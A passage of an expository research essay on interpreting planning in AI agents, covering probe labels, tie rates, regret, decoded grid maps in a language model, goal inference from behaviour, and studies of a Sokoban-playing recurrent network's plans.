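Some researchers keep a single label and make it consistent. *TwoLIP*, a method for learning policies in the form of programs from a few expert demonstrations, assumes that the expert always gives the same action in a given state, while acknowledging that any equally good action would also be valid. Consistency makes the labels easier to learn. If a solver breaks two-way ties by tossing a coin, no probe can be expected to match it in more than half of the tied states. If the solver always prefers up, a probe can learn that convention from the agent's coordinates and score close to 100%, even if the network never learned it. (A network trained to imitate the solver's own paths may have learned it.)

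A set-valued label counts any optimal move as correct, which removes the arbitrary choice but makes guessing easier. In an open square area with m cells per side, most cells have two optimal moves out of four, and cells in the same row or column as the goal have one. A random guess is right m/(2(m + 1)) of the time, or 45% for m = 10, compared with 25% for a single label.

Guessing the same move everywhere can do far better than that. If the goal is always in the bottom-right corner, "right" is optimal in every cell outside the last column. On the 10 × 10 area, this constant guess scores 91% with set-valued labels, but 50% with single labels from a solver that breaks ties at random. A probe that scores 90% with set-valued labels may therefore have found nothing in the network, and a researcher who subtracts the single-label baseline will not notice.

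Different chance levels also distort comparisons between tasks. Arghal and colleagues' agent scored 100% on open grids, where random moves would be right about 45% of the time, and 66.6% in mazes without loops, where they would be right 25% of the time. In the mazes, the agent achieved (66.6 − 25)/75, or 55%, of the possible improvement over chance. The raw percentages therefore somewhat understate how hard the mazes were for the agent.

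Training a probe on sets requires another decision. The probe can give a separate yes or no for each action, according to whether it belongs to the set. Or it can output one probability p(a) for each action and train on the loss

−log Σ p(a), summed over the actions in A*(s),

which is low as long as the probability falls somewhere in the set. A layer that stores only the agent's next move, when that move is optimal, can do perfectly on the second task. It will do worse on the first, because knowing that the agent will go right doesn't reveal whether down was just as good. So the first tests whether a layer represents the whole optimal set, and the second whether it represents at least one optimal move. Neither tests whether it represents the move the agent will make, for which only behaviour labels will do.

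Researchers can sometimes use distance to the goal as the solver label instead of a move. This label has no ties, because all shortest paths from a cell have the same length. Arghal and colleagues trained probes to predict it, and the best one was off by 2.67 moves on average. That error is too large to distinguish routes whose lengths differ by two moves, although it may come from the probe. Distance is also less informative about behaviour than a move label, since an agent can represent how far away the goal is without representing which way to turn.

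### Tasks with a single solution, and reporting the tie rate

The other approach is to remove ties from the task. A maze without loops has only one route between any two cells if the agent doesn't backtrack, and in chess a researcher can select positions with only one winning move. A single label is then correct, and chance accuracy is as low as it can be.

But this changes what the task tests. In a maze without loops, only one route leads to the goal, so the task can't show whether the agent compares routes. GPT-OSS-20B also made most of its mistakes in mazes, so using them replaces one source of disagreement with another. Keeping the open grids and discarding the tied cells is no better, because the only cells left are in the goal's row or column. A network that could only move straight towards the goal would pass.

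Activation patching only requires that the two inputs have no optimal move in common, though each can have several optimal moves. If right and down are optimal on one input, and right and up are optimal on the other, the agent may go right on both. A patch that perfectly carries the relevant information would then leave the move unchanged, and a researcher would record a false negative.

Whichever labels they use, researchers can report the tie rate, meaning the share of tested states with more than one optimal move, and score tied and untied states separately. On a grid this takes very little computation. A single search outwards from the goal gives every cell its distance, and the optimal moves in a cell are those that lead to a neighbour whose distance is one lower. In chess it means evaluating every legal move instead of only recording the engine's top choice. Ruoss and colleagues did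 this for about 530 million positions. Their data therefore contain the differences in value between moves as well as the labels, and anyone can use them to check how many of a network's apparent errors were nearly as good as the move the solver happened to return.

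## Suboptimal actions that follow from other objectives or mistaken beliefs

Setting ties aside, agents also choose moves outside the optimal set. The regret of an action is the value it gives up compared with the best one:

regret(s,a) = V*(s) − Q*(s,a).

Every optimal action has zero regret. On the three-by-three grid, going down from the start has a regret of −4 − (−5) = 1. Stepping away from the goal on an open grid has a regret of 2, because the step takes one move and undoing it takes another.

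A solver computes these values from a reward that the researchers chose and from the true state of the game. An agent can therefore incur regret because it optimises something else, misjudges the state, or chooses badly given its own objective and beliefs. In the first two cases, the agent may still plan flawlessly, but a probe for the solver's plan would miss the agent's plan. Some cases are harder to classify, such as apparently wasted moves in Sokoban that give a network more time to compute.

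### A different objective

Suppose a level offers a reward of 1 three steps from the start and a reward of 1.5 eight steps away in the other direction, and the episode ends at whichever the agent reaches. Reinforcement learning usually includes a discount factor, γ, which multiplies a reward by a number between 0 and 1 for every step of delay. The near reward is then worth γ³ and the far one 1.5γ⁸:

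| Discount factor | Near reward | Far reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.970 | 1.384 |
| 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.646 |

A solver with a discount factor of 0.99 goes for the far reward, while an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 goes for the near one. The agent's choice has a regret of 0.414 under the solver's values and zero under its own. Rerunning the solver with a discount factor of 0.9 would give labels that fit the agent's plan.

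If the discount factor γ is unknown, a researcher can try to infer it by moving the far reward. When that reward is k steps further away than the near one, it is the better choice as long as 1.5γᵏ > 1. This holds up to k = 3 for a discount factor of 0.9 and up to k = 40 for 0.99. So an agent that stops choosing the far reward at k = 4 seems to have a discount factor of about 0.9.

But an agent that doesn't discount and can only plan six steps ahead would switch at the same point, because the far reward is then seven steps away. That agent has the solver's objective and a planning flaw. Moving both rewards can distinguish the two explanations. With the near reward at five steps and the far one at eight, the discounting agent goes for the far reward, while the short-sighted agent can only find the near one.

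### A mistaken map

An agent that is mistaken about where a wall or the goal is can plan perfectly and still make a suboptimal move. Arghal and colleagues looked for such cases in their grid experiments. They recorded GPT-OSS-20B's activations in layer 15 at the end of the prompt, before the model began to reason. A two-layer probe used these activations and a cell's coordinates to predict whether the cell held the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. Applying the probe to every cell produced a map. The probe often marked several neighbouring cells as the agent or the goal, so the researchers kept the most probable cell for each. They then computed the optimal policy on this decoded map and compared the agent's moves with it.

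Averaged over the five grid sizes, 82.5% of the agent's moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong on the true grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map. This share was much higher in sparse grids than in mazes:

| Wall density | Moves optimal on true grid | Moves optimal on decoded map | True-grid errors optimal on decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (open) | 100% | 94.6% | no errors |
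| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 0.4 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 84.4% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
| 1 (maze without loops) | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

Arghal and colleagues conclude that a substantial fraction of the failures may come from inaccurate or fuzzy representations of the grid rather than from a lack of goal-directedness. The 57.9% is a rough figure because it averages percentages from conditions with very different numbers of errors. Averaging over wall densities instead gives 61.1%. Weighting each density by its error rate gives about 51%, since the agent makes most of its errors in mazes, where the decoded map explains the smallest share of them. Weighting each grid size by its error rate gives about 63%.

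### Whether the mistakes belong to the agent or the probe

The decoded map can be wrong even when the agent's representation is right. On fully open grids, all of the agent's moves were optimal, yet 5.4% were suboptimal on the decoded map. Unless the agent was lucky, the probe must have misplaced something. If the agent acted on the decoded map and chose well, its moves should fit that map better than they fit the true grid, but they fit it worse at five of the six wall densities.

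An appendix to the paper gives the reverse of the 57.9% figure, the share of moves wrong on the decoded map that were right on the true grid. This share was higher than the original one for the smallest grids (86.6% against 48.3%), the largest grids (61.1% against 60.1%) and mazes (60.9% against 37.4%). In these conditions, then, the true grid explained a larger share of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map than the decoded map explained of those that were wrong on the true grid.

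Okcu and colleagues have more direct evidence that probes can be at fault. In 15 states, they asked the same language model whether each neighbouring cell was blocked, and also trained probes to read this from its activations. The model's answers were all correct. Probes using activations from before the model's reasoning were right 73.3% of the time for the left cell and between 80% and 100% of the time for the other three. They caution that a separate question may lead the model to recover information it did not use when it moved.

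Some of the fuzziness in the decoded maps may also come from how Arghal and colleagues trained their probe. Each grid has only one agent cell and one goal cell, so they repeated the rare cell types in the training data until all types were equally common. A probe trained this way will tend to label too many cells as the agent or the goal, even if the network's representation is sharp.

### How many errors a decoded map would explain by chance

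A wrong move can also be optimal on the decoded map by coincidence. If the decoded map were unrelated to the true grid, a random move would be optimal on it about 45% of the time in open space and 25% in a maze. But the decoded map is similar to the true grid, so a move that is wrong on the grid is usually wrong on the decoded map too, which makes the rate for wrong moves lower.

Suppose the goal is directly to the agent's right on an open grid, but the probe places it one row too low. Right and down are then both optimal on the decoded map. Down is one of the three wrong moves on the true grid, so the map would explain a third of random errors. If the goal is instead four cells right and three down, placing it one row too low doesn't change which moves are optimal, so the map can't explain any errors.

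The baseline for the 57.9% could therefore be close to zero or close to half, and the paper doesn't report it. The reverse rate in the appendix measures something else. To estimate the baseline, researchers could take each state in which the agent erred, substitute the other wrong moves, and count how many are optimal on the decoded map. The 88.4% for sparse grids would probably stay well above this baseline, since the optimal moves on the decoded map and the true grid rarely differ there.

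Even a result far above the baseline could be a false positive for mistaken beliefs. The probe recovered walls less reliably than the positions of the agent and the goal, and on a map with missing walls the best move is more often straight towards the goal. An agent that represented every wall correctly but always moved towards the goal would make the same errors that such a map explains. The researchers would then attribute those errors to its beliefs rather than to how it chooses moves. One check is to remove all the interior walls from the true grid and compute the optimal moves again. If this empty grid explains as many errors as the decoded map does, the decoded walls add nothing to the explanation.

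### Several candidate positions, and patching

In response to the lower accuracy on the decoded map, Arghal and colleagues point out that keeping only one position each for the agent and the goal discards the uncertainty in the representation. When they repeated the comparison with the 3, 5 and 10 most probable positions, the agent's moves fitted the decoded maps better than the true grid, across grid sizes and wall densities. They interpret this as the agent planning under a distribution over plausible states.

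This is weaker evidence than it looks. The scoring seems to count a move as correct if it is optimal for any of the candidates, so extra candidates can add acceptable moves but never remove them. With candidates for the agent's position to the left of the goal, above it and below it, the moves right, down and up all count, and a random agent scores 75%. Scoring against the true grid doesn't add acceptable moves in this way. A fairer comparison would blur the true positions by the same amount, or report how well random moves do against the same candidates.

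Their patching experiments give little evidence that the decoded map guides the moves, although single-layer patches can miss information that is spread across layers. In 456 runs, they patched a single layer with activations from a grid where the agent or the goal was in a different place, and the chosen move never changed. These runs included layer 15 and the text positions that the probes had used. The move changed only when they patched all the layers at once, and it stayed the same in all 144 control runs where it should have.

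All these runs used 7 × 7 grids, and the researchers selected cases where the agent chose an optimal move in both versions. Even a successful patch would therefore have shown only that the agent uses information about the grid, not that mistaken maps cause its mistakes. A more informative test would be to start from a state where the agent errs, patch in activations from which the probe decodes a correct map, and see whether the error disappears.

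### Separating beliefs from choices

Accepting every candidate position ignores how probable each one is. Okcu and colleagues instead average over all the states the agent might think it is in. They take a probability for each state from probes, and a value G(s,a) for the state that each action leads to from the model they had fitted to the agent's own moves. With E as the average over the decoded states, they split the expected regret of the chosen action a into two parts:

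- the belief–action gap, max E[G(s,a′)] − E[G(s,a)], where the maximum is over the available actions a′;
- the value of perfect state information, E[max G(s,a′)] − max E[G(s,a′)].

Suppose the agent assigns a 60% probability to the goal being on its right and 40% to it being on its left. A correct move is worth 1 and a wrong move 0. Going right has an expected regret of 0.4. All of this regret comes from uncertainty, because no other move is better given the agent's belief, so the belief–action gap is zero. Going left has an expected regret of 0.6, with 0.4 from uncertainty and 0.2 from choosing the worse move.

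In states that the probes hadn't seen in training, the belief–action gap fell from 0.316 for moves made without reasoning to 0.199 for moves made after it, while the part due to uncertainty rose from 0.384 to 0.472. Reasoning seemed to improve the agent's choice of move but make its picture of the grid less certain. However, the probes may just have become worse at reading that picture. Their accuracy at finding the agent's exact cell fell from 34.8% before reasoning to 13.1% after it, but the agent may have represented its position just as accurately throughout.

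Okcu and colleagues also tracked the model's preferred move as it reasoned, and repeatedly asked it whether the four neighbouring cells were walls, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. The preferred move changed from optimal to suboptimal 161 times, and in 66 of these cases all six answers remained correct. Mistaken beliefs about these six facts can't explain those 66 changes, though a mistaken belief about a wall further along the route could.

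Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, attribute more of the poor play to how models choose actions. They studied three language models, including GPT-OSS-20B, in games with hidden information, such as simplified poker. Linear probes predicted the hidden facts from the models' activations, and acting optimally on these predictions would have improved the payoff in about 95% of games. As a control, the researchers trained the same kind of predictor directly on the information in the prompt. It stayed near chance for some of the hidden facts, but did almost as well as the probe at predicting how often an opponent would choose each action, which is close to a simple count.

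The disagreement with Arghal and colleagues may be partly due to the probes. An inaccurate probe makes an agent's errors look like mistaken beliefs. Sobotka and colleagues define a model's beliefs as the most accurate information that a linear probe can extract. This definition makes errors look like a failure to use good information. Steering the models' activations towards particular beliefs had only a weak effect on their actions, so the models may not rely much on the information the probes extract.

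### Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from planning flaws

To infer values from the agent's moves, Okcu and colleagues had to assume that the agent tends to move towards the states it values most. Some such assumption is unavoidable, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show. Their paper is about human preferences, but the basic result holds for any agent. They describe a policy π as the output of a planner p, a function that takes a reward R and returns a policy:

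π = p(R).

The planner contains all the agent's biases and limitations. The observer knows π perfectly, in every state, and wants to recover R.

For any policy π and any reward, some planner produces π when given that reward, because a planner can ignore the reward and always return π. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any goal. More test levels don't help, because the argument already assumes that the observer knows what the agent would do in every level. The experiment that separated discounting from short-sightedness worked only because it compared two particular explanations. An agent whose planning fails in the right places could match the discounting agent on every level.

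Preferring the simplest explanation of an agent's behavior does not rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and a reward by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs both. Computing the policy π from the pair takes very little extra code, so no pair can be much simpler than π. Yet several absurd pairs are almost as simple as π. One combines a planner that always returns π with a reward of zero for everything. Another combines a reward of 1 for doing whatever π does with a planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward. Both programs need only the code for π and a few more lines.

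Simplicity also can't distinguish a goal from its opposite. If a planner and a reward together fit the behaviour, then reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner reverse it back produces another pair that fits equally well. The new program is longer by only a couple of minus signs, but it changes the explanation from "the agent wants to reach the goal and navigates fairly well" to "the agent wants to avoid the goal and is terrible at it".

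Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones. This step of the argument is weaker. The shortest program for an agent's policy might work by combining the agent's real goal with its real planner. Then the reasonable explanation would be about as simple as any other, and a preference for simplicity would not count against it. This seems more plausible for a small network trained on one reward than for a person. Someone would still have to rule out the reversed version by assumption, though few people would object to that in a grid game.

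Researchers can also learn about planners from cases where they know the reward. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) mentions earlier work that learned a model of behaviour from a dataset of known rewards and policies. For game-playing agents, researchers could train many networks with different known rewards and discount factors, and record how their moves typically differ from the solver's. This approach assumes that the agent under study errs in similar ways, and that each network pursues the reward it was trained on.

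### What evidence about beliefs adds

Activations can provide evidence that no record of behaviour contains. If a map decoded from them is correct, and interventions show that it guides the agent's moves, then a wrong move comes from the agent's objective or its planning rather than from a mistaken map. An agent that detours to collect a useless key may value keys or may plan badly when a key is present, and its map of the grid could be accurate in either case. Sobotka and colleagues found that their language models consistently favoured certain action letters, which one could call an odd preference or a flaw in how the models choose actions.

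*General agents contain world models* (2025) relates an environment's dynamics, an agent's goal and the agent's policy. Planning derives an optimal policy from the dynamics and the goal. An observer can also infer something about the goal from the dynamics and the policy, or about the dynamics from the agent's policy for several known goals, but both inferences require a competent agent. The paper's method recovers the environment's actual dynamics, up to an error bound, not the subjective model that the agent uses to choose its actions.

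That subjective model can matter even when the agent's goal is known and its planning is perfect. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that chooses between treatments 0 and 1, with the goal that as many patients as possible recover. In its training environment, 40% of patients have a certain blood pressure reading. Treatment 1 cures all of these patients and treatment 0 cures half. The system's model of both treatments' effects is exact in this environment.

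Now a second drug gives every patient that reading. The data don't show how the other 60% will respond to either treatment in this condition. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that fit all the data so far. In one, treatment 1 cures 80% of all patients and treatment 0 cures 20%. In the other, treatment 1 cures 40% and treatment 0 cures 80%. Two systems with these models would behave identically in training but choose opposite treatments once the second drug is introduced.

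The data show that treatment 1 must cure at least 40% of patients and treatment 0 at least 20%. For each treatment, another 60% might or might not be cured, so the advantage of treatment 1 lies between −40 and +80 percentage points. An observer can rule out a choice only when the whole range is on one side of zero, which is more likely if the new condition was already common in training. If the system learns that something has changed but not how, the observer can't rule out anything. In the example, evidence from the activations about which model the system holds would settle which treatment it prefers.

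Bellot and colleagues also relax their assumptions in ways that correspond to the three causes of regret. If the system's beliefs about the training environment may be slightly wrong, the lower limit in one version of the example drops from −40 to −55 points. If the system pursues a proxy that is satisfied in at least 90% of the cases where a patient recovers, the limit drops to −64. If the proxy has no known connection to recovery, the limit drops to −100, and past behaviour gives no information about which treatment the system will choose. If the system chooses imperfectly, noticing only differences above some threshold, an observer can rule out a treatment only when the other one is better by more than that threshold.

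## Sokoban plans that are partial, revised and unlike a solver's

An agent can have the same objective as a solver and see the whole board correctly, yet still hold a plan that no solver would return, because the plan is unfinished. For example, the plans of a neural network that plays Sokoban start as fragments and change while it plays, sometimes after it has begun to carry them out.

### The game and the agent

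In Sokoban, the player walks around a walled floor and pushes boxes onto targets. Walking into a box pushes it one square if the square beyond it is free. The player can't pull a box or push two at once, so a box pushed into a corner without a target stays there, and the level is lost. The standard levels have four boxes and four targets in an 8 × 8 area.

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the agent's design, called DRC, for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM. Each layer stores a short list of numbers for every square of the board and updates them mainly from the numbers for that square and its neighbours, along with a summary of the whole board. The version in the studies below has three layers and runs them three times per game step, so it does nine rounds of computation before each move. Its memory carries over to the next step, so the network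 can continue an unfinished calculation. The design does not include the rules of the game.

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. They tested whether the agent copes with new levels, learns from little data and plays better with more time to think, and it did all three. After a billion steps of training it solved 99% of test levels, while a network whose structure imitates a planning algorithm solved 56%. The agent also solved more levels when given "thinking steps", during which it was held still at the start of a level while its network kept running. But complicated heuristics might also produce such behaviour, so later researchers looked for the plans themselves.

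### Labels from the rest of the episode

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained their own DRC, which solved 97.3% of unseen levels. At every step they gave each square of the board two labels:

- the side from which the agent will next enter the square;
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it.

Either label can also be "never". Both are behaviour labels, because Bush and colleagues could fill them in only after an episode had ended, by looking at what the agent had done.

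A three-by-three board without interior walls shows why this matters. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner, the only box is in the centre, and the target is in the top-right corner. The agent can push the box right and then up, by moving up, right, down, right, up. Or it can push the box up and then right, by moving right, up, left, up, right. Both solutions take five moves, and no solution is shorter. Suppose the agent plans the first and the solver returns the second. Here are the box labels at the start, with the agent's before the slash and the solver's after it:

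| | Left column | Middle column | Right column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | never / never | never / right | never / never |
| Middle row | never / never | right / up | up / never |
| Bottom row | never / never | never / never | never / never |

A probe that reads the agent's plan without error matches the solver's push labels in six of the nine squares, all of them squares where neither plan involves a push. Always answering "never" would match in seven. The labels for the agent's own movement agree only in the two corners that the agent doesn't enter under either plan, so the same probe would match the solver in two squares and "never" would match in four. The probe is right in every square when it is scored against behaviour labels.

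### What the probes recovered

Bush and colleagues' smallest probes took as input only the 32 numbers that one layer stores in its cell state for a square. With five possible labels, such a linear probe has 160 weights. Because most squares have the label "never", the researchers used the F1 score instead of accuracy. The F1 score for a label combines the share of the probe's predictions of that label that are right with the share of the true cases that it finds, and the researchers averaged it over the five labels. If 90% of squares are "never", a probe that always predicts "never" has 90% accuracy but an average F1 of only 0.19.

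| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Raw board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's next entry | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Next box push | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |

The baseline in the last column is weaker than it looks because it uses only the contents of the square itself, while the activations can hold information from across the board. When Bush and colleagues gave the probes a 3 × 3 patch of squares, the baseline rose to 0.46 for entries and 0.52 for pushes, while the best scores from the activations rose only slightly, to 0.90 and 0.95. The gap is still large, and a linear probe given so little of the board could hardly work out a route by itself. The network must have brought information about distant parts of the board to the square where it is needed for the plan.

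Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues found much the same in a DRC they trained separately. On a harder set of levels, with probes that read all three layers together, they report an F1 of 86.4% for box directions and 72.3% for agent directions. The box probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. The agent score may be lower partly because of the label, which they describe as the direction in which the agent leaves a square. Bush and colleagues also tried that label, and their smallest probes recovered it less well than the side from which the agent enters a square.

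The form of the label also matters. A solver normally returns a plan as a list of moves, so Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the agent's action at each of one to ten steps ahead. These probes took a whole layer as input and had 64 times as many weights as the single-square probes, but only slightly outperformed the raw-board baseline. The agent seems to store its plan as a map of what happens in each square, with no list of moves that a linear probe can read.

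### How the plans grow and change

Applying the box probe to every square produces a map of arrows, and repeating this after each update shows how the map develops. In the examples that Bush and colleagues published, chains of arrows grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, several at a time, until they meet. Some early chains later change. In one level, the arrows first lead a box down a corridor to the nearest target, but pushing it there would cut the agent off from another box. A few updates later, they follow a longer route. In other levels, chains from two boxes lead to the same target until one switches to a free target.

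Bush and colleagues also altered levels during play. When they added a wall across a planned route, the arrows switched to another. When they removed a wall and opened a shorter route, the arrows switched to it in three of the five examples and stayed on the longer route in the other two. A solver run again on the new board would find the shorter route every time. On boards with no player, for which a solver has no moves to return, the network still connected boxes to targets.

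To measure the growth, both teams held the agent still and scored the decoded plan after each update. Its F1 score rose, and Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues found that the chains of arrows also became longer. The rising F1 shows that the plan is getting closer to what the agent later does, though both teams treat it as a rise in the plan's quality. An agent that immediately chose a hopeless route and stuck to it would have a perfect score from the first update. Some of the rise that Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues found may also come from their probe, which may decode early activations less well because they left the first five steps of each episode out of its training data.

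Six thinking steps raised the agent's success rate on medium-difficulty levels by 4.7 percentage points, which is better evidence that the plans themselves improve. In levels that the agent solved only with this extra time, it had otherwise pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early, often before it had a plan for the rest. With the extra time, the agent newly solved 6.9% of levels but failed another 2.2% that it had solved without it, whereas A* doesn't lose a solution by running for longer.

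### Steering the agent with its own plan

If the agent uses the decoded map, changing the map should change its route. Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a short and a long path for the agent to walk, and another 200 with a short and a long route for one of the boxes. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. The researchers then edited the activations using the directions their probes had learned, adding the one for "never" at the squares of the short route and the one for the appropriate arrow at the start of the long route.

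After these edits, the agent solved 90% to 99% of the walking levels and 56% to 81% of the box levels by the long route, depending on the layer. With random edits of similar size, it did so in 28% to 34% of the walking levels and 4% to 32% of the box levels. The edits also separate the agent's plan from the optimal one, because the decoded plan and the agent's behaviour both move to the long route while the solver label stays on the short one.

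Wall squares always have the label "never", so the edit may have worked partly as an imaginary wall, which would make the long route a sensible response. Leaving out the "never" edits did lower the success rate, more for walking than for pushing. But an imaginary wall doesn't explain why adding arrows alone was enough for the agent to solve levels from a further set of 200, all of which it failed by default.

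Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues ran a harder test on about 24,000 cases from ordinary difficult levels. They edited the plan at a single square and checked whether the agent's action changed to match. On average, it did in 49.3% of cases for box directions but only 7.1% for agent directions. Many edits failed because the new push would have trapped the box. When they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked, the figures rose to 82.5% and 20.7%.

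Agent directions steered the agent almost perfectly in one study and barely at all in the other. Differences between the levels probably explain most of this gap. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues suggest that the agent follows its box plan where it has one and relies on agent directions otherwise. In Bush and colleagues' walking levels, all the boxes were in one region and the agent had nothing to push on the way there, so no box plan competed with agent directions on that walk. The probe may also partly explain the low figure, since Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues later reached 53.2% by editing individual channels of the network instead.

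### Looking for the solver's plan at the first step

A researcher who started from the solver would naturally run A* on each level, record the solution as a list of moves, and train a probe to recover that list from the agent's activations at the first step. The probe would almost certainly fail, for reasons that have little to do with whether the agent plans.

Bush and colleagues' probes for future actions show that a solver's list of moves is the wrong format for testing the agent's plan. Even with labels for each square, a test at the first step comes too early, because some chains of arrows are still short and others lead to targets that the agent will later abandon. If several solutions are equally short, the solver may also return one that the agent never considers.

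These problems compound when the probe has to recover the complete plan. Suppose a level has four boxes, and after one step the network has settled each box's final route with a probability of 70%, independently of the others. It has then settled all four routes in 0.7⁴, or 24%, of levels. If the solver chooses the same route for half of the settled boxes, the probability that a box's route is both settled and the same as the solver's is 35%. Even a probe that reads the network perfectly would then match the solver's whole plan in 0.35⁴, or 1.5%, of levels. A researcher seeing that figure would conclude that the network has no plan at the first step, although it has settled an average of 2.8 of the four routes.

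Waiting until later in the episode would help with the unfinished routes, but not with the solver's choice among equal solutions. It would also make the task easier in a way unrelated to planning, since fewer boxes would be left to move.

### Walking in circles

The agent's behaviour at the start of a level can look worse than its plan. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues noticed that it sometimes walks in a circle back to the same square without touching a box, which they call pacing. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1 points, so no optimal solution contains such a cycle.

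A solver's values don't account for time spent thinking, because the solver finishes its calculation before the first move. The DRC has to calculate while it plays, and its ordinary version has no action for standing still, so it has to keep moving to gain more time. A cycle of four steps loses 0.4 points, while completing the level earns 10. Without the discount on later rewards, the cycle raises the expected score if it increases the chance of completing the level by more than four percentage points.

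Such a cycle looks erratic when scored move by move. If the agent steps away from a box and then back, the solver labels the first step a mistake and the second optimal, although both serve the same purpose. Someone who saw only the labels might think the agent had made a mistake and then corrected it.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues collected 13,702 cycles from medium-difficulty levels and found that most began within the first five steps, when a wrong push is most likely to ruin the level. On hard levels, they compared steps inside cycles with steps at the same point in other episodes. The F1 score of the decoded box plan was 51.1% at the start of a cycle and 68.1% in the comparison group. During cycles, the score rose by 0.96 points per step and the plan gained 2.03 squares per step, compared with 0.60 points and 1.37 squares outside them.

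Plans improve faster during cycles, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because a poor plan has more room to improve. Both groups closed about 2% of the remaining gap to a perfect score per step. The comparison does show that the agent moves in cycles when its plan is poor, and that the plan keeps improving during those cycles.

Their experiments give stronger evidence. Making the agent think for six steps before it moved removed about 75% of the cycles in its first five steps. In another test, the researchers held the agent still when it was about to begin a cycle, for as many steps as the cycle would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed the path it would have taken after the cycle for at least 30 steps. So in most of these cases the agent needed only the extra time, not the walking.

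They also trained versions of the agent that received a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving. The smaller the penalty for standing still, the more these agents did it, while the total number of steps spent on cycles and standing still stayed roughly constant. We would expect this if training rewards delay and the agent delays in whichever way is penalized least.

Some cycles are probably accidents, since a quarter of them persisted even with the thinking steps. It is also unclear whether the network represents that it is stalling. A probe for whether the agent was in a cycle had an F1 of 31.0%, compared with 12.8% for always answering yes. The weak score can't rule out such a representation, but reinforcement learning could have strengthened a habit of circling when the plan is poor without one.

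### Two equal routes

In one of Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues' hand-made levels, a single box is next to its target and the agent can choose between two equally good paths. It takes three steps along the right-hand path, walks back to the start and then follows the left-hand path to the end. The detour adds six steps, which lowers the agent's score by 0.6 points.

A tie like this is harmless for a solver, which can take either path, but it seems to have caused this agent's mistake. The agent's first three moves are optimal, and so are its moves after it returns to the start. Only the three steps back are wrong, and they make sense only as a switch from one good plan to another. The agent can carry out either plan but doesn't reliably stay with the one it starts. When the researchers strengthened the arrows for one path at the first step, the agent followed that path without turning back.

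Another level, almost empty, shows that the agent keeps revising its plan during play. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues imposed a roundabout route for a box by editing the box arrows on the first four steps, and the agent followed it. When they stopped editing on the fifth step, the agent switched to a shorter route. This revision improved the plan, unlike the switch between two equal paths, which only wasted time.

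### Whether the agent searches

Both teams agree that the agent has a plan that guides its moves, but they disagree about how it forms the plan. Bush and colleagues think its planning strongly resembles bidirectional search, which works forwards from the starting position and backwards from the goal until the two searches meet. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues conclude, with low confidence, that the agent does not explicitly search.

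Bush and colleagues' case rests largely on the decoded maps, in which chains grow from both ends and routes disappear when they prove blocked or conflicting. They also ran a behavioural test, with 80 levels for each of several corridor lengths. The agent starts beside a box that it could push straight onto a target at the corridor's entrance, but doing so would shut it out from a second box at the far end. With corridors of 2 squares, the agent solved at least half of the levels without extra thinking time, but with corridors of 14 squares it needed three thinking steps to do so. That fits a process that works back from the end of the corridor a few squares at a time.

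The maps are less conclusive about whether the agent evaluates its plans. They are selected examples from hand-made levels, and Bush and colleagues decoded them from different layers in different cases. A route may vanish because the agent compared it with another and rated it worse, or because a local rule weakens any chain that runs into an obstacle. The local rule would not require the agent to evaluate the plan as a whole.

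Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues saw no sign that the network stores a separate value for each competing plan, as one might expect if it weighs several. A probe on a whole layer recovered the network's overall estimate of future reward, explaining 97.7% to 99.7% of the variance. However, this estimate depends mostly on how many steps remain, so the probe may just have been counting the squares on the agent's route. Probes on single squares did worse, and the researchers saw no sign of separate plan values when they inspected the output.

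They also compared the number of thinking steps the agent needed on each level with the number of positions A* had to examine. They report no correlation, although the caption of their plot describes a weak one towards the end. The levels that are hard for the agent therefore don't seem to be the same ones that are hard for A*, at least with the estimate they used, which adds up each box's distance to its nearest target.

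This is good evidence against something like A* inside the network, but not against search in general. A* examines positions one after another, while the DRC updates every square at once. On an open floor, 60 squares lie within five steps of a given square. A program that handles them one at a time needs 60 operations, but a network that spreads information to adjacent squares needs about five updates. Its thinking time would depend on the length of the routes and hardly at all on how many there are. The data fit this, since levels that needed more thinking steps tended to have longer optimal solutions.

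The missing values don't rule out search either. If two chains grow at the same speed, the shorter one connects first, so the network can select it without storing a value for either chain. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues later traced such a preference for shorter chains to the network's weights and described the process as bidirectional search.

Much of the dispute is about definitions. Bush and colleagues require an agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences and act on them, and they count repairing a blocked route as evaluation. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues define search as requiring a choice among several plans. An agent that keeps a single plan and repairs it would satisfy only the first definition. The two teams also studied different networks, one trained for 250 million steps and the other for two billion, so each team could be right about its own network.

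### What behaviour labels leave out

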